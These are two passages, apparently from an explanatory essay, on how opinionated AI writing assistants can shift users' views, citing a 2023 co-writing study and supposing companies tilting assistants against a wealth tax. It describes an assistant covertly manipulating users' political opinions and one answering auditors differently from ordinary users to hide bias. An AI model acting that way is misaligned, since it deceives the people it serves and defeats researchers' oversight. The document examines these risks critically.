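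AI may influence people's views even when they haven't asked it about politics. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted towards it too. A single writing task can't show what years of daily use would do, and people may hold firmer views on taxes than on social media.

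An owner who tried this would risk losing customers, because those who noticed the bias could move to a rival with different interests, if there was one. But if all the AI companies opposed a tax, their assistants might all lean against it, and a customer who compared them would find nothing unusual.

This kind of influence would also be harder to trace than a donation. Super PACs have to report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, so journalists could work out what the industry spent against Bores. A company that changed how its assistant described a wealth tax would have no spending to report. Researchers could look for bias by asking the assistant thousands of questions, but they would miss it if the assistant answered ordinary users differently.
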